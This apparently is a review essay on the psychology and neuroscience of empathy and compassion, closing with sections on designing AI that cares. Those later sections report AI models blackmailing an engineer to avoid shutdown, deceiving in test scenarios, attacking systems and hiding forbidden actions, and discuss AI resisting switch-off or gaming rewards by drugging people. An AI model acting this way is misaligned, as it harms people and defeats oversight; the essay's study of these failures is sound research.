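Some psychologists think these biases come from people's motives rather than from a limit on how far empathy can extend. In 2014 Jamil Zaki argued that people approach or avoid empathy depending on what they expect to gain or lose by it. If he is right, a fan who feels no empathy for a rival may be able to feel it but not want to.

In 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne studied why people tend to feel less for eight suffering children than for one. This tendency appeared only among people who expected the researchers to ask them for a donation. It was stronger in people who were good at controlling their emotions, which suggests that they were holding back feelings that might cost them money.

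Cameron's group later designed the feel-or-describe card task that Scheffer and colleagues gave to people with amygdala damage. In 11 studies with 1,204 people, published in 2019, volunteers chose to empathize only about a third of the time. They rated empathizing as harder and more unpleasant than describing, and thought they were worse at it. When the researchers told some volunteers that they were good at empathizing, those volunteers stopped avoiding it. *Empathy at the Gates* (2022) concludes from this line of research that it may be too early to discard empathy as a moral guide, because people can learn to direct it better.

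The role of effort is less certain than it first appeared. The 24 healthy volunteers in Scheffer's study also rated feeling as more effortful than describing (3.2 compared with 2.4), but they chose to feel about half the time. Those who found feeling more effortful were no more likely to avoid it (a correlation of −.09). *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) also found no reliable link between people's choices and how effortful, unpleasant or difficult they found empathy. Both samples were small enough to miss a moderate link, but they were also older than the people in most online studies, who may have just wanted to finish quickly.

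### Is compassion any better?

Bloom replies that compassion and reasoning guide moral action better than empathy does. He could even use the motivational account to argue that if people have to decide whom to empathize with, they need a principle for deciding, and they could act on that principle directly.

Principles, however, may not motivate anyone. Small and colleagues also taught people about the inconsistency between giving to one victim and giving to many. Afterwards, people gave less to the single victim and no more to the many, so the lesson reduced total giving. This result deserves little weight now that the basic effect has failed to replicate, but nobody has shown that reasoning alone makes people generous.

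Compassion also shares some of empathy's faults. Batson regards the feeling he produced for Sheri Summers as concern for her, so his experiment counts against compassion as much as against affect sharing. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (2017) found in four studies that people who scored higher on empathy, including empathic concern, condemned accidental harm more severely. They may have focused more on the victim than on whether anyone was at fault. People avoid compassion too. The column *Pandora's Box* (2021) describes experiments with the card task in which people preferred describing a suffering person to feeling compassion, and chose compassion less often than empathy when they had to pick one.

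Law and colleagues compare feeling and reasoning most directly, since their study included both organ donors and effective altruists. More empathetic people gave more impartially, contrary to what Bloom's view predicts, and in the ordinary volunteers empathy predicted such giving better than reasoning did. However, their empathy score combined empathic concern, awareness of one's own feelings and a lack of psychopathic traits. It didn't measure affect sharing, so Bloom could accept the result as evidence for compassion.

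The dispute is therefore partly about what "empathy" means. Few of these studies separate sharing someone's pain from caring about it, which is hard to do with questionnaires. Researchers can separate the two better by training people in one and then the other.

### Training empathy, then compassion

Singer's group began with one volunteer, Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist. According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, he thought about neglected orphans while in a scanner, having seen them in a documentary the day before. When he tried only to share their pain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate became active, and he felt very distressed. When he switched to compassion, he felt warmth and a wish to help, and the activity shifted to regions linked to reward. The experience of a single expert in compassion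 meditation is weak evidence, but his reports gave the group a hypothesis to test.

Olga Klimecki, Singer and colleagues tested the effects of training on beginners in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014). Twenty-five women took a six-hour course in sharing others' feelings, practised at home, and later took a six-hour course in compassion. Another 28 learned memory techniques. Both groups watched videos of suffering people while their brains were scanned.

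| | After empathy training | After compassion training |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings during the videos | Increased | Fell back |
| Positive feelings during the videos | No gain reported | Increased |
| Brain regions with more activity | Anterior insula, middle part of the cingulate | Ventral striatum, front of the cingulate, medial orbitofrontal cortex |

Singer concludes that "compassion fatigue", the exhaustion that nurses and other carers often suffer, is misnamed. She thinks they burn out from sharing other people's distress, and that compassion would protect them. The idea is useful, but the study doesn't test it, because the women in it weren't carers and nobody measured burnout.

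The experiment also had design problems. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* notes that the researchers didn't assign the women to groups at random, and that women who practised more showed no greater change. Everyone learned empathy first, so some of the distress might have faded by the second course anyway. The women also knew which feeling each course was meant to produce. The order can't explain everything, because the same research group had already found that compassion training alone increased positive feelings and activity in similar regions (Klimecki-Lenz et al., 2013, *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*).

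### Paying to help a stranger

The Zurich Prosocial Game measures helping rather than feelings towards people in videos. Players guide a character through a maze to reach a treasure worth half a Swiss franc before time runs out. They can stop to open a gate for another player, which takes time. In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) found that women helped more after a day of compassion training, but not after a day of memory training. When the other player couldn't return the favour, those who had practised compassion longer increased their helping more. This study didn't assign people at random either.

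In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering*, Weng, Fox and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned people to train in either compassion or reappraisal. The compassion group spent half an hour a day for two weeks following recordings that taught them to direct compassion towards a loved one, themselves, a stranger and someone they found difficult. People often repeat phrases in such exercises, and *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* gives the example "May you be free from suffering". The other group practised reinterpreting upsetting events so that they hurt less. This was a demanding comparison because both groups learned a skill that could make them feel better.

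Afterwards the volunteers watched a player with $10 give $1 to someone who had nothing. Each volunteer had $5, and for every dollar they spent, the unfair player had to give the other person another $2. Spending $2 would leave those two players with $5 each. The compassion group spent $1.14 on average and the reappraisal group $0.62, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations that only just reached statistical significance.

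The payment also cost the unfair player money, so the volunteers might have paid in order to punish him. But in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, the compassion group spent no more than the others when their money could only punish. Within the compassion group, people who became less agitated by pictures of suffering gave more (a correlation of .45), as Batson would expect.

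The result is still fragile. Of the 56 people who finished, Weng and colleagues excluded 15 who suspected the other players weren't real, which left 20 people in one group and 21 in the other. They didn't measure generosity before the training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Nine months of practice

The much larger ReSource project, also led by Singer, enrolled 332 people who had never meditated. Its two main groups took three courses of three months each. Every course began with a three-day retreat and continued with weekly classes and daily practice.

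| Course | What people practised | What improved most | 
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Attention to the present moment and the body | Attention |
| Affect | Care, gratitude and compassion | Compassion |
| Perspective | Seeing their own and others' points of view | Theory of mind |

The two main groups took the Affect and Perspective courses in opposite orders. *Differential benefits of mental training types* explains that this let each course serve as a control for the other, so that enthusiasm, attention from teachers and belief in the programme couldn't easily account for a difference between them. A third group took only the Affect course, and a fourth took the tests without training, to show how much people improve through repetition alone.

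Three months of practising compassion improved compassion more than theory of mind, and three months of practising perspective-taking improved theory of mind more than compassion. This is some of the best evidence that caring about people and understanding them are separate abilities.

The researchers also measured prosocial behaviour in 13 ways, described in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (2018). According to *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* (2022), training in loving-kindness increased altruistic acts, such as giving with nothing in return, but not behaviour that follows social norms, such as punishing unfairness. Most of the measures were laboratory tasks, and people who sign up for nine months of mental training are probably keener to change than most people.

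### How much depends on the comparison?

Many smaller studies compare people who have taken compassion training with people on a waiting list. The trained group knows it is supposed to report becoming kinder, an expectation the waiting group doesn't share. Giving the control group another activity, known as an active control, reduces this problem.

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, pooled randomized trials in healthy adults. Meditation had a moderate effect on compassion and empathy, but no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or feeling connected to others. The paper reports that compassion rose significantly only when the control group was a waiting list. The effect was almost the same size with an active control (a correlation of .37, against .36 with a waiting list), but that estimate was much less certain (95% interval from −.04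 to .78). The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that the effect disappears against an active control, as many people have assumed.

The same caution applies to their most striking finding, that compassion rose significantly only when one of a study's authors taught the course. The effect was .42 with an author as teacher and .26 without, but the difference between the two was not significant. The quality of the studies is a bigger worry, since Kreplin and colleagues rated 61% of them weak and none strong. Many of the compassion studies also measured self-compassion, and people can become kinder to themselves without becoming kinder to others.

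A later meta-analysis, *Compassion-based interventions in Asian communities* by Kariyawasam, Ononaiye and Irons, did find larger gains when interventions were compared with waiting lists than with active controls, but the gains were again in self-compassion.

A good active control is hard to design, because it should make people expect to become kinder without training them to be. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* by comparing a compassion app with a placebo that they described to volunteers as oxytocin, a hormone that would increase their compassion. But with 57 people divided among three groups, their trial could reliably detect only large differences.

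### What lasts, and what reaches daily life

Training has produced modest gains in recent research. In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023), a randomized trial by Singer's group, people trained with an app for ten weeks, either alone or with a partner. Their compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, but their theory of mind didn't change. Niazi (2026), in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, reviews drugs, brain stimulation and training, and concludes that the effects are usually small to moderate and often temporary. Mindfulness programmes of more than 24 hours had an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. Niazi also warns that improvements in the laboratory often fail to carry over into everyday helping. The review was broad and didn't formally grade the evidence, but the individual studies give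 little reason to disagree with it.

Longer practice may help. In her 2025 review, Singer reports that some changes in the ReSource project, such as better awareness of bodily signals, appeared only after six to nine months, and she warns against apps that promise results in minutes. Whether the benefits last after practice stops is a separate question. Weng's volunteers played the money game right after their two weeks of training, and nobody tested whether they were still more generous a month later.

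## What does the neuroscience of caring suggest for building AI that cares?

Training in compassion changes people only modestly, partly because they already have other motives. AI developers have more control, since they choose what a system learns from and what it is rewarded for. Several researchers have proposed ways to build concern for people into AI, and most of these proposals draw on the neuroscience of empathy or parental care.

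### AI that understands people

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already do well on theory of mind tests. In a study published in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several models 40 false-belief problems like the Sally–Anne task. To pass a problem, a model had to get all eight versions of it right, including some in which the character's belief was true. The oldest models passed none, while OpenAI's GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

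The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. It did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at spotting a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it. GPT-4 tended to answer that it couldn't tell whether the speaker knew the remark was hurtful, but it usually got the answer right when asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not.

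Small changes to the stories could make older models fail. In 2023 Tomer Ullman described a bag full of popcorn with a label saying "chocolate". An earlier model correctly predicted that someone reading the label would expect chocolate, but gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Much stronger models have since replaced these older models, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do. High scores should also be interpreted with some caution, because models learn from text that includes the published tests.

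In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argued that an AI would resemble a sociopath if it could predict how people feel but gave their feelings no weight in its decisions. They proposed making artificial agents vulnerable by giving them a body, or something like one, to keep in good condition, so that they could learn to connect others' states with their own.

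The comparison with sociopaths is only partly right. People with psychopathic traits understand others slightly worse than average, and they do harm because other people's interests get in the way of what they want. A system that understood people but had no aims of its own would have no reason to swindle them. The proposed remedy would also give an AI a motive to resist being switched off, because it would have to protect itself. People born unable to feel pain are still upset by others' injuries, so concern doesn't require sharing a particular vulnerability.

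Users also distinguish between understanding and caring. In nine studies reported in 2025 by Matan Rubin and colleagues, 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their accounts of emotional experiences. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them, and the difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. But in a 2025 paper by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. People may admire a caring message from an AI but get less from it because they don't believe the sender cares.

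### Maternal instincts

The best-known proposal is to give AI maternal instincts. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, made it at a conference in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any smart AI with goals to develop two further aims, staying alive and gaining more control, and doesn't think people can keep such a system subservient. He bases the proposal on the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He added that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to give AI this instinct technically.

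His last argument is sound, since an agent that wants people to live has a reason to keep wanting that. But an agent would have the same reason to keep any goal, including a bad one, so developers would have to get the instinct right the first time.

Parental care is a less reassuring model for AI than the metaphor suggests. Numan (2016), in *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, defines parental behaviour as behaviour towards an immature member of the same species that makes it more likely to survive. An AI's care for adult humans would not fit this definition, since they are neither immature nor members of its species. Care is also conditional, as hungry virgin mice may attack pups they would otherwise look after. The drive to reach an infant is separate from treating it kindly, so an AI that merely sought people's company would not necessarily be good for them.

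A baby doesn't really control its mother. She responds to its needs but overrules its wishes, for instance when it wants to crawl towards the stairs. An AI that treated adults this way might keep them safe while taking most decisions out of their hands.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"...*, he wants to build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. There would also be many simple ones, such as "Don't run people over", an example given in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun compares the guardrails to animal instincts, and notes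 that parental instincts also lead people to care for helpless creatures of other species. This partly answers the objection from Numan's definition. But LeCun says people do this even with species they might otherwise eat, so this kind of care is not something to rely on.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The TechCentral.ie column that reports his view adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave when incentives change. A reply to Thagard, *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, agrees with him but argues that another problem is that simulated emotions are often strategic, whereas a mother's care isn't.

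The chemical part of the objection is the weaker one. Voles can bond without oxytocin receptors, and female rats can learn to care for pups without the hormones of pregnancy, so even in animals no single chemical seems essential. For safety, whether an AI feels anything also matters less than whether it would keep protecting people when doing so no longer served its other goals. Simulated caring would be good enough if it met that standard, which an AI that simulated caring only to serve its other goals would not.

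### How could a circuit recognise a friend's suffering?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has spent several years studying the mechanism that Hinton leaves open. In his view, the cortex and some other brain regions start with almost no built-in knowledge and learn throughout life. Genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem train these regions with rewards and punishments, such as the reward a hungry person gets from eating. Compassion must therefore, he thinks, depend on some innate circuit that makes a friend's suffering unpleasant. Byrnes wants to understand how that circuit works because someone may one day build an AI that learns in the same way, and its designers would have to write its rewards.

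Genes can't wire a circuit in advance to respond to a particular learned thought. Suppose Joel hears by phone that Nadia's mother has died. His knowledge of Nadia, of mothers and of death consists of patterns of cell activity that formed during his lifetime and differ from anyone else's, so his genes can't have wired those particular cells to a "feel bad for a friend" circuit. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. LeCun's empathy guardrail has the same problem, since an engineer can't hardwire "care when someone suffers" until something in the system reliably signals that someone is suffering.

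Byrnes sets out his solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Applied to Joel, it has four steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people switch on a signal that means roughly "I'm thinking of a person". Through learning, the signal also comes on when the person is absent, just as someone may shudder on hearing that there is a spider behind them.
2. The signal briefly draws Joel's attention away from his own bodily sensations. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment therefore reflects how Nadia seems to feel.
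3. A group of cells that has learned to predict Joel's own displeasure responds to this idea, because it resembles the ideas that went with his own bad moments.
4. The circuit now receives two signals that it can use, "person" and "displeasure". Together they mean that someone else seems to be suffering.

Byrnes calls step 3 a "transient empathetic simulation". It lasts a fraction of a second and needn't be kind, since noticing a rival's pain can be enjoyable. What happens next depends on two more signals, one for whether the person is a friend or an enemy and one for how important the encounter feels. Byrnes gives no equation, but the circuit he describes works roughly like this:

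reward = importance × friendship × how the other person seems to feel

The friendship value is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If Nadia is a friend (+1), the encounter has an importance of 1 and she seems to feel −8, then Joel gets a reward of −8, which is a punishment. If she were an enemy (−1), he would get a reward of +8. Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit.

Much of this is hypothesis. There is good evidence that hypothalamic circuits drive hunger and, in mice, parenting and fighting. Byrnes is confident about the person detectors and the learned predictions that trigger innate reactions. He is less sure of the shift in attention, and describes the compassion/spite circuit as speculative and oversimplified. Nobody has found the cells for the "person" signal or the friend–enemy signal. Many neuroscientists would dispute his starting point, that the cortex learns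 its concepts from scratch.

Some findings fit the hypothesis. Byrnes guessed that the "person" signal might come from the medial preoptic area, where Hong's group later found cells that mice need for both parenting and comforting stressed adults. In Hein's small study of football fans, a rival's pain activated a reward region, as expected if the response to pain changes sign for rivals.

The evidence on shared pain is less favourable. Step 3 requires cells trained on one's own feelings to respond to someone else's, but in Krishnan's scans and in the recordings from rats, patterns learned from felt pain mostly failed to detect observed pain. Byrnes could reply that a small group of cells active for a fraction of a second would not show up in such data. If so, only recordings from the right cells could test the idea.

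### Why looking away pays

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes works out what this circuit would do in everyday life. He calls its response to a friend's feelings "Sympathy Reward". This reward makes people want their friends to be happy, and he thinks it underlies much of morality. But it responds to how others seem to feel, and only while a person is thinking about them.

In the example, Joel starts at −8. If he helps Nadia and she recovers to −3, his reward rises to −3. If he stops thinking about her, it rises to 0, so this circuit rewards ignoring her more than helping her. Byrnes lists other ways to escape the discomfort: seeing the sufferer as less than a person, as an enemy or as unimportant, or deciding that she is fine. He suggests that people drift into all of these because it makes them feel better, which would explain why dehumanizing others comes so easily.

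This is close to what Batson found when he gave people an easy escape, and to the finding that people feel less for a crowd when they expect to have to pay. Byrnes thinks people don't always look away partly because of "Approval Reward", the pleasure of being liked and admired. The same circuit produces this pleasure when a person believes someone else is thinking about them. Many of us like to imagine that others see us as kind.

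Sympathy Reward has further side effects. It makes people favour friends over strangers, and it can lead someone to help one person at the expense of others, which Byrnes considers the main valid point in Bloom's case against empathy. It gives other people a reason to fake distress. It also gives people some motive to slip a happiness drug into a sad friend's drink, although Approval Reward usually prevents this.

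These side effects would be more dangerous in a powerful AI. If its reward depended on how people seemed to feel, it could get more reward by making them look happy, drugging them or ignoring anyone it couldn't help. Copying the human circuit would copy its faults. Byrnes wants to understand the circuit so that designers can choose what to borrow, and says he doesn't necessarily want AI to have the human drive for status.

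### Does empathy come free?

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises by itself in any system that learns as the brain does, which would make it easier to design AI that cares. A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it learns to estimate rewards and applies the estimates to new cases. "I am being hugged" and "Ahmed is being hugged" share most of their meaning, so an estimate that fits the first should partly carry over to the second. Evolution could then strengthen this tendency or restrict it to one's own group.

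Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon correct the mistake. Someone who likes tofu might expect to like feta because the two look alike, but after tasting both they have a separate opinion about each. In the same way, a child soon discovers that somebody else's hug doesn't feel like anything.

The learning rule for prediction errors shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a baby's estimate of the reward from someone else's hug starts at 0.5 because of the resemblance, the actual reward is 0 and the learning rate is 0.4. The estimate falls to 0.3 after one hug, 0.18 after two and 0.04 after five. For the estimate to last, something must provide a real reward when another person is happy, or stop the learning. Byrnes thinks evolution supplied a circuit that does this.

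A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that caring may not need an extra circuit if other people's welfare reliably predicts one's own, as it does for small children. Byrnes answers that people drop other childhood habits once those habits stop being rewarded, and that teenagers often care little about their parents' happiness even while they depend on them. But rats respond strongly to another rat's shock only if they have been shocked themselves, so learning contributes something. The evidence from psychopathy favours Byrnes, because people with psychopathy can learn and understand normally and still care less about others.

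### Training a model to treat others like itself

Another approach is to create the overlap between self and other rather than wait for it to arise. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), drawing on neuroscience research on empathy. Their method uses activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for each piece of text.

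The researchers ran the model on a prompt about itself and then on a matching prompt about someone else. They trained the network to push the average squared difference between the two sets of activations towards zero. For example, if the activations were (0.2, 0.9) for itself and (0.6, 0.5) for Bob, each pair would differ by 0.4, and the average squared difference would be 0.16. They generated the prompts from three templates and repeated the training with five random starting points for each of three models, which took about 65 minutes in total.

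They then tested the models with a story in which Bob, a burglar, plans to steal an expensive object from one of two rooms and asks the model where to look. The model's goal is to keep the object, so sending Bob to the wrong room counts as deception.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
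| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general conversation test stayed the same for the smallest model and dropped slightly for the other two. The drop in deception is large, but it is unclear what the models learned. The prompts came from three templates, so the models may have learned only to give Bob the answer they would give themselves in this kind of story, which would look like honesty without being a general commitment to it. Many people would also think lying to a burglar is right, so the test doesn't measure good judgment or concern for the victim.

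Kidney donors show more overlap between their responses to their own pain and a stranger's, but training that removed the distinction between self and other would produce something closer to emotional contagion than to affect sharing. An assistant also has to keep track of what its user doesn't know, so too much overlap would make it less helpful. Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta suggests that the overlap may disappear if a model keeps learning after the overlap training and earns more reward by telling itself apart from others. Testing the models again after further training would show whether it does.

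### Does trained concern carry over?

All these proposals depend on whether a disposition trained in one setting carries over to others. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a fault found in an earlier test. In one fictional scenario, an AI reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

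The researchers retrained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in several ways and measured how often it gave in to temptation in three such scenarios.

| Added training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
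| Examples of advising users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples differed most from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as the largest set of examples similar to the test, while using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them also behaved better on a broader set of tests. Practice in judging other people's choices seems to have changed the model's own choices. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the company's statement of its values.

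Training on situations close to the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its good conduct were tied to the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues think that when training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

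Earlier training also affects what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values, which suggests that examples of kind behaviour don't determine by themselves what a model will care about.

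These experiments measured whether models did harm, not whether they cared. In a sample of its reasoning, the retrained model rejects blackmail because it would violate Kyle's privacy, betray the model's principles and undermine legitimate decisions. It gives less attention to the possibility that the evidence could destroy his marriage. A model could follow such principles without any concern for Kyle. Following them may be enough to prevent blackmail, but it wouldn't necessarily lead the model to help someone when no principle required it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they developed the methods with their own company's models.

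Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training, meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't, but nobody can yet reliably predict which will.

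Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so Lindsey's team examines a model's activations to try to find out what it was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they try to infer a motive from a brain scan. AI researchers have an advantage, though, because they can record every unit in the network, change any of them and run the same situation again.
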